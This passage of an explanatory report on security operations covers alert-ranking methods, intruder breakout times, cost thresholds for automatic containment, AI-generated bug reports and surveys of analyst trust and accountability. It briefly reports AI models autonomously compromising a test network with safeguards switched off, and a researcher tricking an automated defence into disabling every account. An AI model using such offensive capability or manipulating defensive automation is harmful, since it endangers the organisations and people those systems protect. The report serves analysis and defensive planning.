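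An analyst disagreed with the classifier in only one event, in which the classifier had labeled the file benign. This was the classifier's only possible missed attack in these data, and the investigation was still open when the study ended. Nobody had opened the explanation, so the tool did not help bring the case to light.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed the three people who maintained the classifier. All three said that the explanations lacked a confidence figure and that the model's output would be hard to judge without one. They wanted the model to indicate low confidence so that people would know where to look. The only "uncertain" verdict among the 17 events was one of the few for which an analyst opened the explanation. This is consistent with what the maintainers wanted, but one event is too few to show that the verdict drew the analyst's attention.

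### How Microsoft ranks incidents

A ranking can direct analysts' attention by changing what is at the top of the screen, without analysts having to open anything. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes how Microsoft's security product, Defender, ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, for tens of thousands of customers. Large organisations have up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve about half of them, according to earlier work that the paper cites.

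The method adapts a formula called BM25, which search engines use to rank documents by the words they contain. Here, an incident takes the place of the document and its "words" are facts about the alerts, such as the rule that fired, the attack technique or the presence of an important server. Each fact adds to the score:

score = Σ m × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)] × 3f / (f + 1 + L / L̄)

The logarithm measures how rare the fact is. N is the number of incidents across Microsoft's customers in the past 30 days, and n is the number of those that contain the fact. The last part measures repetition, where f is how often the fact occurs in this incident. L is the total number of facts in the incident, counting repeats, and L̄ is the average of L. Microsoft's security researchers can raise or lower the weight of particular facts with the multiplier m, which is between 0.1 and 2.

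One unusual sign can outweigh a noisy rule that fires repeatedly. Suppose an attack technique appears in 1,000 of a million incidents, while a severity label appears in half of them. With natural logarithms and m set to 1, the technique's rarity is about 6.9 and the label's is about 0.7. In an incident of average length, one occurrence of the technique adds 6.9 to the score, while ten occurrences of the label add only about 1.7 because each repetition adds less than the one before.

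Analysts see the score, rounded and capped at 100, and the facts that contributed most to it. These explanations are exact because the score is the sum of the facts' contributions. The ranking is meant to show urgency, not whether an incident is real, and the score is not a probability.

### Agreement with experts

To test the ranking, security researchers went through the full queues of 1,000 customer organisations and picked the 20 incidents in each that most needed attention. They did not know how any method had ranked them. The table shows how many of the experts' top ten each method also placed in its own top ten, on average:

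| Ordering | Incidents in common with the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 |
| By time | 1.4 |
| By severity | 5.2 |
| Microsoft's formula without the experts' multipliers | 7.9 |
| Microsoft's full ranking | 9.3 |

Ranking by severity, the obvious alternative, missed almost half of the incidents that experts would have read first. The multipliers account for a good part of the improvement over severity, so the ranking depends on human judgement even though no human ranks the queue. The security researchers who chose the top incidents never saw the scores, but they may share ideas about what matters with the security researchers who set the multipliers, which would make the test easier.

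The review compared the ranking with expert opinion, not with what investigations later found, so it did not measure missed attacks. If the experts and the formula both ranked a real attack fortieth, the result would count as agreement. Freitas and colleagues have published expert rankings for 499 older queues, which other researchers can use to test their methods, but these labels also record priority rather than investigation findings.

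### Whether opening an incident shows that it mattered

Freitas and colleagues also studied what analysts did after the launch. For each organisation and day, they took the incidents with high severity or a score of at least 80, and compared the ten that their method ranked highest with the ten that a ranking by severity would have put first. The share of incidents whose alert details analysts had opened was 5.8% higher in the method's group, in relative terms. For example, if analysts opened 20% of the incidents in the severity group, they opened about 21.2% in the method's group.

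The two lists were about 80% the same, which partly explains why the overall difference is so small. Where they differed, analysts opened Microsoft's choices 56% more often than those based on severity.

A serious weakness of these figures is that the analysts were using Microsoft's ranking at the time, so its top ten incidents usually appeared first on the screen, while the severity list was hypothetical. People tend to open what they see first, so even a poor ranking could have produced an increase. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that position affects the result and do not present it as proof that analysts became more productive.

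Even without that problem, opening an incident wouldn't show that it mattered, because an analyst might open it, see within seconds that it is harmless and move on. The finding that people kept the default order in 97.4% of sessions also doesn't show that the order was useful, since people often keep defaults. A better experiment would randomly assign each queue one of the two orders and count how many confirmed attacks analysts found in the first hour. Someone would also have to investigate a sample of incidents from further down the queue to find attacks that both orders missed.

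Of the 17 customers who answered a survey about the feature, ten said the scores reflected priority, six said they partly did, and one said they did not. All 17 said the listed facts helped them understand the score. The respondents were volunteers, but the result suggests that people welcome an explanation more when it appears on the screen where they already work and uses terms they recognise.

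Microsoft has also studied its Copilot assistant in live operations. Hahn and colleagues note that the company reported improvements in overall triage and remediation figures, but that such aggregate results do not show how the tool changes an individual analyst's decisions.

### Risk-based alerting

SOCs can also build a ranking from their own alerts. Risk-based alerting, which became popular among users of the log-search product Splunk, raises an alert's priority when there is other suspicious activity on the same machine or account. Some teams that adopted it have reported results such as an 80% reduction in alerts and a rise in the share of real ones from about 7% to 33%. These figures describe only the alerts that remained in the queue, so they can't show how many attacks were missed because their alerts were removed.

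Uetz and colleagues could count those because they tested the method on recorded alerts with known answers, not in a field study. One of their eight datasets came from a real company network on which they had staged an attack. Their version gives each alert five scores between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. They set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven. On average, the largest weight (44%) went to the variety of rules that had fired on the same machine within about an hour, followed by the number of alerts within about a minute (24%). Severity, rarity and irregular timing shared the rest.

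They then supposed that analysts could read just the top 10% of alerts. These are the results for the two datasets with the lowest share of real attacks:

| Dataset | Attack alerts / all alerts | Attack alerts missed, risk-based ranking | Attack alerts missed, severity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS, network alerts | 44 / 9,186 | 1 | 15.4 |
| DEDALE, Windows alerts | 51 / 1,819 | 1 | 43.3 |

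The severity figures are averages because many alerts share the same level. As in ALERT-BENCH, each dataset contains a single campaign, so missing one alert doesn't mean missing the attack. In the first case, analysts would still read about 880 false alarms to find 43 real alerts.

Rarity alone did no better than chance across the eight datasets, even though Microsoft's formula uses it. This is probably because an attack such as a web scan can raise thousands of identical alerts, which then become the most common alerts in that organisation's queue. Microsoft groups alerts into incidents first and measures rarity across thousands of organisations, so one customer's scan hardly affects the count.

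To judge how much else is happening around an alert, the method uses alerts from both before and after it, so the best results require waiting about half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the chance of ranking a real alert above a false one fell from 92% to 75%. They call this drop manageable for teams that need an immediate ranking, but it leaves the method barely better than severity alone. A half-hour wait may still be acceptable for attacks that analysts would otherwise take hours to recognise, like the database break-in at the supercomputing centre.

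The scores can't serve as probabilities either. Uetz and colleagues check calibration with a measure that gives attacks and false alarms equal weight, however rare attacks are. In a queue where 1% of alerts are real, a model that correctly gives every alert a 1% chance of being real would score 0.51, while one that gives every alert a 50% chance would score 0.75. A high result therefore doesn't mean that a team can close every alert that scores below a cost threshold.

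The ranking gives most weight to numerous or varied alerts, so it is best at finding noisy attacks. An attack that raises a single alert would gain little from either of the two main scores. Uetz and colleagues point out that attackers could also avoid a high rank by leaving long gaps between their steps, although one step often sets off several rules at once, which makes this harder.

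## Records of automatic containment and machine-found vulnerabilities

An average intruder takes about half an hour to spread from the first compromised system to a second. A tool or an analyst that needs that long to rank an alert may be too late. Automatic containment avoids this delay by acting before the investigation.

### How fast intruders spread

Security companies call this interval breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) measures it from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another system, and reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. The company calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) measures the same interval and gives an average of 34 minutes. Its fastest case took four minutes. *AI-driven cyber attacks now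 breach networks in minutes* (Williams, 2026) reports that this was 85% faster than the year before.

A half-hour average breakout time is believable because two companies report similar figures. But both averages leave out attacks that somebody stopped before the intruder spread, since those have no breakout time. The averages also hide variety, and ReliaQuest describes attackers as split between those who spread within minutes, in as few as four, and those who persist slowly. A faster response does little against an intruder who has already been in the network for weeks.

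Many SOCs have aimed for a slower pace. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes an old industry target of one minute to detect an attack, 10 to investigate it and 60 to remedy it, or 71 minutes in all. Real teams can take much longer. During the database break-in at the supercomputing centre, about three and a half hours passed before an analyst cut off the server.

In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes the popular idea that AI has made attackers this fast. Breakout times have fallen steadily since 2021, and ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022. MalwareTech also says that triage is a small part of the delay. Once an analyst declares an incident, other departments may have to agree on a response, and the whole process can take days. If the remedy takes 30 minutes, the response is still too slow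 to stop the average intruder, even if an AI triages alerts in a millisecond.

This is a good argument against buying a triage agent just for its speed, but it strengthens the case for automatic containment. MalwareTech recommends immediately isolating a computer when it triggers a type of alert that is rarely false, such as an attempt to copy passwords from memory. A team can always reconnect the computer, but it "can't un-ransom a network". Ordinary security software can already isolate computers this way without a language model.

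### Attacks that cost $168

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says that AI makes attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, although they exploit familiar weaknesses. MalwareTech also argued that September that attackers had barely adopted AI, which now looks out of date.

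The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) suggests what such attacks could become. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

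Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test network had automated controls but no security team to notice and respond, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. The institute had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, but no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

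The attacks were cheap, but slow enough that a staffed SOC would have had hours to react. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median as 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes. These times aren't comparable with breakout times, because compromising a whole network is a much bigger job than reaching a second machine. MalwareTech had estimated $8,000 to $42,000 per success for Claude Mythos Preview, which in April compromised an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. If a capable attack costs less than $200, a company may face many at once, possibly more than its analysts can handle.

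Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested how well the model finds new flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category.

### When to block first

The earlier cost threshold for containment assumed that a review takes no time. In practice, waiting for an analyst gives a real intruder a chance to spread. Suppose breakout times average 29 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, meaning that an intruder who hasn't spread yet is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The share who have spread after t minutes is then

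1 − e^(−t/29)

| Time from entry to containment | Intruders who have already spread |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 7% |
| 10 minutes | 29% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 71 minutes | 91% |

Containment after two minutes instead of 30 would therefore stop about 58% of intruders from spreading who would otherwise have done so. Let p be the chance that the alert is a real attack, B the cost of a mistaken block and D the extra damage when an intruder spreads. Blocking first is cheaper on average when

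p > B / (B + 0.58 × D)

With D set at $100,000, some invented but plausible costs give these thresholds:

| What the tool blocks | Cost of a mistaken block | Chance of attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One laptop for an hour | $200 | 0.3% |
| A payment server for an hour | $50,000 | 46% |
| The same server for six minutes | $5,000 | 8% |
| Everyone's sign-ins for an hour | $1,000,000 | 95% |

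An alert with a 50% chance of being real would justify isolating a laptop but not locking out the whole company. The two rows for the payment server differ only in how quickly somebody reverses the block, and faster reversal lowers the threshold from 46% to 8%. A team therefore needs other numbers besides the model's confidence before it lets a tool act.

An attacker who controls everyone's sign-ins can do far more than $100,000 of damage. If D is $10 million for the sign-in system, the threshold falls from 95% to about 15%. A wrong block and a missed attack are both expensive on important systems like this one, so an analyst's quick check is worth most there, provided that an analyst is on duty to make it.

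Automatic containment also has to wait for an alert. In the payroll clerk's case, Elastic's rule runs every 30 minutes, so the wait averages 15 minutes. A tool that then takes two minutes would block the account after 17 minutes, by which time about 44% of intruders would have spread. An analyst who takes 30 minutes would block it after 45 minutes, by which time about 79% would have spread. In the example of 200 such alerts a month, four of them real, blocking every account would save about $138,000 in damage and cost about $39,000 in mistaken blocks. But it would also lock out 196 innocent employees a month, and a company would probably switch the tool off long before it noticed the savings. A more sensible automatic response would be to ask the user to sign in again with a second proof of identity.

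### Permission in advance

An attacker's AI can make mistakes freely because a failed attempt has few consequences. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) gives some of the agency's examples, such as getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break.

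AI doesn't remove this obstacle, but a company can debate the issue before an attack. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* recommends giving defenders the legal authority to act in advance, subject to review afterwards. Inside a company, that could mean a list of accounts and machines that a tool may block at any hour, and a shorter list that it may block only with a named person's approval.

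### What Microsoft's tool can block

Microsoft Defender has a feature called automatic attack disruption. As Microsoft describes it, the feature first combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. It then works out which accounts and devices the attacker controls, and takes one or more of these actions:

| Action | Effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Other protected devices refuse to communicate with it | An operator releases it |
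| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts most of the device's own connections, but not those to security services | A time limit expires or an operator releases it |
| Contain user | Protected devices refuse access to the account, which still exists elsewhere | The block is temporary, and an operator can undo it |
| Disable user | Suspends the account itself | An operator re-enables it |

Containing a device works even if it is switched off, because the other machines block it, but isolation requires a command to reach the device. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, if a laptop is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days, after which an administrator has to issue the command again.

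Other vendors sell similar tools. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) covers a product, launched in July, for containing "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. "High-confidence" has no standard meaning, so a buyer would have to ask what the vendor measured and on whose data.

The best-documented example of device isolation comes from QNET, a direct-selling company. Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a compromised computer 128 seconds after first detecting the attack. The decision took 102 seconds and the isolation took 26. No analyst was involved, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the computer.

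The 128 seconds begin at detection, whereas breakout time begins at entry. In Microsoft's timeline, the malicious file was opened between 8:30 and 9:22, and isolation came at 9:25. The attacker may therefore have had between about three and 55 minutes, and 55 minutes is well above the average breakout time. Microsoft also chose the case. This single success shows that the feature can work quickly, but not how often it works, how often it blocks the wrong computer or what this attacker would have done next.

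### What 99% confidence means here

Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions. This figure is the precision of its detectors, measured on real customer data. If it is accurate, up to 1 in 100 containments is a mistake. The 99% is a standard that detectors have to meet, so, as with the single accuracy figures in Bono's phishing trial, an operator can't use it to tell which case most needs a second look.

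Precision of 99% is impressive when attacks are rare. By Axelsson's arithmetic, if one incident in 10,000 calls for containment and a detector catches half of them, it can wrongly act on only about one harmless incident in two million to reach that precision. Acting only when several sources of evidence agree makes such precision more plausible, but presumably leaves many real attacks to the analysts. Microsoft's overview gives no recall, calibration results or count of mistaken blocks. It also doesn't separate laptops from servers, although the harm from a mistake differs enormously between them.

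Microsoft decides which past detections were right by combining experts' classifications with the output of machine-learning models and correlations between its products. If those models make the same errors as the detectors, they could count a mistaken block as correct. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, and a customer could ask for a similar trial period in which the tool only records what it would have blocked.

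### Mistakes and how to undo them

Some disruptions that look like errors of AI judgement have other causes, and a model's confidence score is likely to be useful only when the model has misjudged a case. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A higher confidence threshold would have made no difference, because the crash didn't result from misclassifying activity as an attack. Releasing the update to a few machines first would have limited the damage. Badly written blocking rules are another cause, and they block the same innocent activity every time until somebody rewrites them.

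An attacker can also provoke a mistake. In a test that longform.social describes, a researcher named Enriquez tricked Defender's automatic disruption into disabling all 18 accounts on a network, including the domain administrator's. Requiring high confidence would not have prevented this, because the trick worked by producing high confidence. An hourly limit on the number of accounts the tool can disable would have helped, as would a rule that it must always leave one administrator able to sign in.

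Microsoft lets customers exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment but advises against it, since an attacker who takes over an excluded account would not be contained. A compromise is to limit what containment does to a device. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes containment that accounts for a device's role, so that Defender can block a critical system's dangerous connections without taking it offline. Automatic isolation currently applies only to workstations.

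Microsoft says that a security team can undo every automatic disruption action. It says a team can also reverse most other kinds of automatic remedy, such as quarantining a file or stopping a service, after a false alarm. The team can't reverse actions taken through Live Response, which gives an analyst a direct connection to a machine. Having a person take an action therefore doesn't make it easier to undo.

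Undoing an automatic block also doesn't recover the time that people lost. If the tool blocks a server that sends out invoices overnight, nobody may notice until morning. Before allowing automatic blocks, a team could measure how long it takes to notice and reverse a wrong one. The time limit on device isolation is useful because it limits how long an unnoticed mistake can last, but it could also release a computer that an attacker still controls.

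### Bug reports that cost nothing to write

Automatic containment can act before a person has time to look. In vulnerability research, people still check the reports, and machines can produce them faster than people can read them. The best-known case is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, whose bug bounty programme paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. In January 2026, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, the project received seven submissions in 16 hours, bringing the total since the start of the year to 20. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the programme that month.

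Seven reports would be a very small workload for a SOC, but a maintainer may have to trace each claim through the program's code. If each report takes three hours to check, seven take 21 hours, so they would arrive faster than one person could check them, even working without stopping.

LWN lists the measures Stenberg had tried first. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

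These measures failed because AI made it worthwhile to send reports that were unlikely to succeed. If a report takes E worth of work and might earn a reward of R, it is worth sending when its chance of success is above E / R. For a $1,000 reward and $500 worth of work, that chance must be above 50%. If AI cuts the work to $1, anything above 1 in 1,000 is enough, and the maintainer may have to check about 999 invalid reports for each valid one. Ending the bounty removes most of the incentive to send unlikely reports, but it also removes a reward for people who find real flaws.

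Reporters also had an incentive to exaggerate severity. Stenberg complained that every report was labelled critical, which makes the label useless for deciding what to read first. A model's severity rating might be more informative, but to find out, a project would have to compare it with its maintainers' ratings of past reports, including the ones they rejected.

A ban on AI would also have excluded useful reports. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg can point to over 100 useful AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. That figure doesn't give a precision without the number of bad reports, since 100 good reports would be an excellent result out of 200 but a poor one out of 10,000. Having another model check reports first could mean that valid ones are dismissed. The slides for Stenberg (2026), *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, list AI tools that do this among the technology's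 harms, and AI tools that find real bugs among its benefits.

The two kinds of report differ mainly in who did the checking. A reporter who runs the program and shows the flaw working has done much of the work that a pasted model output leaves entirely to the maintainer. Projects can therefore refuse to read any report that lacks a working demonstration, an option a SOC rarely has, though they will miss some real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. Maintainers can also run the models themselves. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Such access would let a project decide when to search and how many findings to take on.

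### A thousand patches in a month

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month and that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

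A count of patches leaves out the invalid reports that maintainers had to read and the valid ones not yet fixed, so it can't show whether the backlog is growing. It also doesn't show how many of the patched flaws a machine found or an attacker could have used. The kernel has far more contributors than most open-source projects, and a library with one volunteer maintainer could receive the same kind of reports and fix hardly any.

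The next delay is at the organisations that use the software, because a patch protects nobody until they install it. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes an NCSC plan for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. An agent that changes a hospital's systems overnight could break something as easily as one that blocks an account, and a change to software that people depend on is often harder to undo than a blocked login.

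## What analysts and managers say about responsibility, trust and skill

Many SOCs own tools that can delete files or block machines automatically but leave those features switched off. Operating records don't show why, so researchers have to ask the people who made that choice.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Their paper opens with the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. New detection software detected the malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this was not unusual, because false alarms had left most SOCs unwilling to allow any automatic decision that might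 disrupt the business.

Human control failed at Target because people had the final say and didn't act. But nobody knows how many harmless files automatic deletion would have removed if Target had left it on. The fear that automated tools will cause disruption is also reasonable, because a researcher got Microsoft's tool to disable every account on a test network.

### Facts that aren't in the alert

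The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's description of the queue rather than a count. The survey respondents who gave figures differed widely. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

When the interviewers asked what a "false positive" was, some analysts separated the tool's mistakes from benign triggers, as Yang and colleagues do. One incident responder said benign triggers were very common. Another SOC had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The SOC felt it couldn't turn the rule off, presumably because a real attack would trigger it too. This example could also count as the tool's mistake, since a better rule would check where the words appeared.

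Analysts see the local knowledge needed to dismiss benign triggers as a human strength, and the survey respondents mostly agreed that judging alerts required keeping up with network changes. But people don't always have this knowledge. One analyst described a flood of unusual traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either. Five of the seven SOCs served outside customers, who decided how much to share, and some analysts lacked the security clearance to see a customer's network diagrams. Local knowledge is therefore a reason to involve a person who has it, and an AI tool with access to a good record of changes might know more than an outsourced analyst.

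### Why people want the final decision

In the survey, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed with a statement that having a human in the loop was important for detecting and first analysing possible attacks, and that automated systems could not do this work alone. Because the statement combined two claims, the answers don't show whether practitioners doubted that machines could do the work or would want a person involved even if they could. Only two of the 20 used tools based on machine learning, and the survey predates today's triage agents.

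Blame is another reason for caution. An engineer at an outsourced SOC said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, and others mentioned possible fines. Under Elkan's threshold, an analyst who is blamed for a missed attack but faces no penalty for a false alarm will escalate at almost any probability of an attack, and the customer pays for the extra investigations. The analyst's final decision thus reflects their own incentives, which may not match the organisation's costs.

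Some of these analysts didn't make the final decision. One lead analyst said the team could notify customers but had no authority to cut off communications on their networks.

Interviews are good at uncovering reasons like these, but people can't always describe how they decide. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a working SOC judged real alarms from that SOC and justified their verdicts. The verdicts were right in 83% of cases, but the justifications were rarely correct. Experienced analysts may recognise patterns they can't put into words. If most of the alarms were false, the employees could also have done well by habitually labelling alarms false. In both cases, a manager who keeps a person in charge because people can explain their decisions may not get correct explanations.

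### Nineteen interviews and 720 questionnaires

The journal *Digital Threats: Research and Practice* published a study in 2025 based on interviews with 19 cybersecurity professionals. OwnYourAI's *Human Factors in AI-Driven Cybersecurity*, a commercial summary of the study, reports that 79% preferred combining human and AI work, 63% were sceptical of AI alerts, 47% showed automation bias and 37% showed confirmation bias (favouring findings that fit what they already believe).

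These percentages match 15, 12, nine and seven people out of 19. The study's abstract gives 65% for the sceptics, which is a small error, since 12 out of 19 is 63% and 13 is 68%. Percentages also make the results of 19 interviews look more precise than they are. Even if the 19 had been a random sample, the true share who prefer a mixture could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The 47% comes from interviews, so it isn't comparable with the over-reliance that Bono measured in the phishing trial.

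*Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) seems to contradict the 79% figure. It surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response and found that they wanted either a person or a machine to handle the work entirely, with little desire for anything in between.

Both findings could be true if analysts want to automate some tasks and do others themselves, but don't want to share a single task with the AI. For the payroll clerk's alert, an analyst might be happy to let a tool collect the sign-in history by itself but insist on deciding alone whether to suspend the account. Such an analyst would least like an arrangement where the AI recommends a verdict and a person approves it, which is what many people mean by a human in the loop. Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually. Their survey measures analysts' preferences,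 and an arrangement analysts dislike might still catch more attacks.

### Who answers for an AI mistake

In May 2026, ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 security professionals who used AI in their work. In *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), 50% said their organisation ultimately held human decision-makers accountable when an AI-recommended action led to an incorrect outcome. Another 21% said it depended on how serious the problem was, 10% said accountability was ambiguous and 8% said nobody clearly owned the mistake.

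The remaining 11% or so had not yet faced the situation. Excluding them raises the 50% to 56%. The phrase "human decision-makers" could mean the analyst who clicked "approve", the head of the SOC or the executive who bought the tool, so the result doesn't show that half of organisations blame analysts.

ISC2 also reports that 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes. It appears to have calculated this by subtracting the share who said they hadn't from 100%. If so, anyone who answered by describing their employer's policy would count as having seen a mistake. The report gives no equivalent figure for human recommendations, so the 89% isn't evidence that AI makes more mistakes than people.

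Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, argues that people who carry the risk must also have the mandate, training and time to challenge the tool. ISC2's published results don't show how many have that authority, but they suggest that many approve output they don't fully understand. About 24% of respondents said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the tool had produced it, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. But 63% were spending more time reviewing AI output than a year earlier, so employers evidently allow some checking.

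Whether analysts have enough time to check the AI's recommendations depends on the workload. Two of the heaviest users of the university SOC's AI companion took a median of eight to ten minutes per ticket. At ten minutes each, one person can check 48 recommendations in an eight-hour shift without a break. If 200 arrive and each needs approval, that person will have to approve about 150 with little or no checking, but may be held responsible for all of them. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which makes careful checking look like poor performance.

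A team could check whether its analysts have real authority by looking at what happens when they disagree with the tool. If overruling it requires a manager's approval or a long written defence, while agreeing takes one click, the analysts are responsible for decisions that the tool mostly makes. It would be fairer to hold analysts responsible for the checks the team gives them time to do, and to hold whoever set the tool's threshold responsible for the mistakes that threshold predictably lets through.

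### Trust in the tool and in oneself

Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports on a November survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI tools for SOCs. Of the respondents, 39% had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Kelly also writes in the headline that trust is still lacking. The survey figures measure use rather than trust, and a team can run an agent on every alert and still check all of its verdicts. An "autonomous investigation" could also end with either a report for an analyst or automatic closure, which require very different amounts of trust.

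Other surveys report different adoption figures because they ask about different things. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a vendor's page about a survey by the training company SANS, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. An analyst occasionally pasting a command into a chatbot could count as use in one survey but not in another.

People may also overestimate their ability to supervise AI. Swimlane, which sells security automation, polled 500 security professionals and leaders at US and UK organisations that use AI. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, reports that 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, and calls this reassuring. The respondents were rating themselves and didn't have to find any errors. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw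 an AI's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks that it had wrongly labelled harmless.

Almost half of them (48%) said they would rely on their own judgement if a recommendation conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. The others might ask a colleague or look for more evidence rather than follow the AI. The question covers only conflicts that the analyst has noticed, but a wrong recommendation is most dangerous when the evidence on the screen seems to support it.

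*Too Much to Trust?* (2025), which combined a survey of 248 people with 24 interviews, found that analysts accepted less accurate output when the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They were presumably judging the output by the quality of its explanation, which is sensible only if good explanations usually accompany correct output.

ISC2 and Swimlane surveyed only people or organisations already using AI, so they probably missed those who had tried it and given up. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, interviewed 15 people at a large financial organisation where AI tools were available but little used. The reasons interviewees gave included mistrust of the tools and worry about their jobs. There was also little feedback on how well the tools worked, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

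How much analysts and managers trust AI does not show whether human review catches more attacks. Analysts who wrongly close an alert usually never find out, so they can't report the mistake in a survey. Surveys also capture AI errors only when someone notices them, so they leave out attacks that both the AI and the reviewer missed. Comparing the AI with the reviewer requires a test on alerts with known answers.

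### Routine triage as training and as a burden

Reviewing an AI's work requires skill, and the AI may be taking over the work that builds that skill. In Swimlane's survey, 43% said they were spending less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities, while 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills. Muncaster's headline says that AI "limits skill development", although only that 24% reported this. ISC2 asked whether AI had reduced hands-on learning opportunities at the respondent's workplace, and 37% said it had, while 36% said it had not.

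Swimlane's chief executive, Cody Cornell, says routine work has been one of the ways analysts learn the fundamentals. A new analyst who investigates fifty sign-ins like the clerk's learns which mobile carriers route their customers abroad, how the company's VPN appears in the logs and what the payroll team normally opens on a Monday. If an AI closes those fifty alerts, the first one the analyst sees may be one the AI couldn't resolve, and the analyst won't know what an ordinary case looks like. Of Swimlane's respondents, 47% expect AI to make it harder to enter the profession.

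But routine work also wears people out. ISC2 surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). Kessel's *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform* (2026) reports that nearly half of them were exhausted and 47% felt overwhelmed by their workload. In Tines' *Voice of Security* (2026), 76% of respondents had experienced burnout, and teams spent an average of 44% of their time on manual or repetitive work that they could have automated. Tines sells software for automating such work. Muncaster also cites a 2025 report by Abnormal AI, another vendor, in which 73% of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers.

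These surveys cover much more than triage, so they can't show how much of the exhaustion comes from false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alarms as tedious work that can lead to burnout, but also cite earlier research that traces burnout to management problems such as how SOCs assess performance. Halving an analyst's alerts may not help much if the manager then doubles the target for the rest. In ISC2's AI survey, 48% said AI had reduced their stress and 32% said it had increased it. Of those with more stress, 74% were spending extra time reviewing AI output, compared with 57% of those with less stress, although the survey can't show that the reviewing caused the stress.

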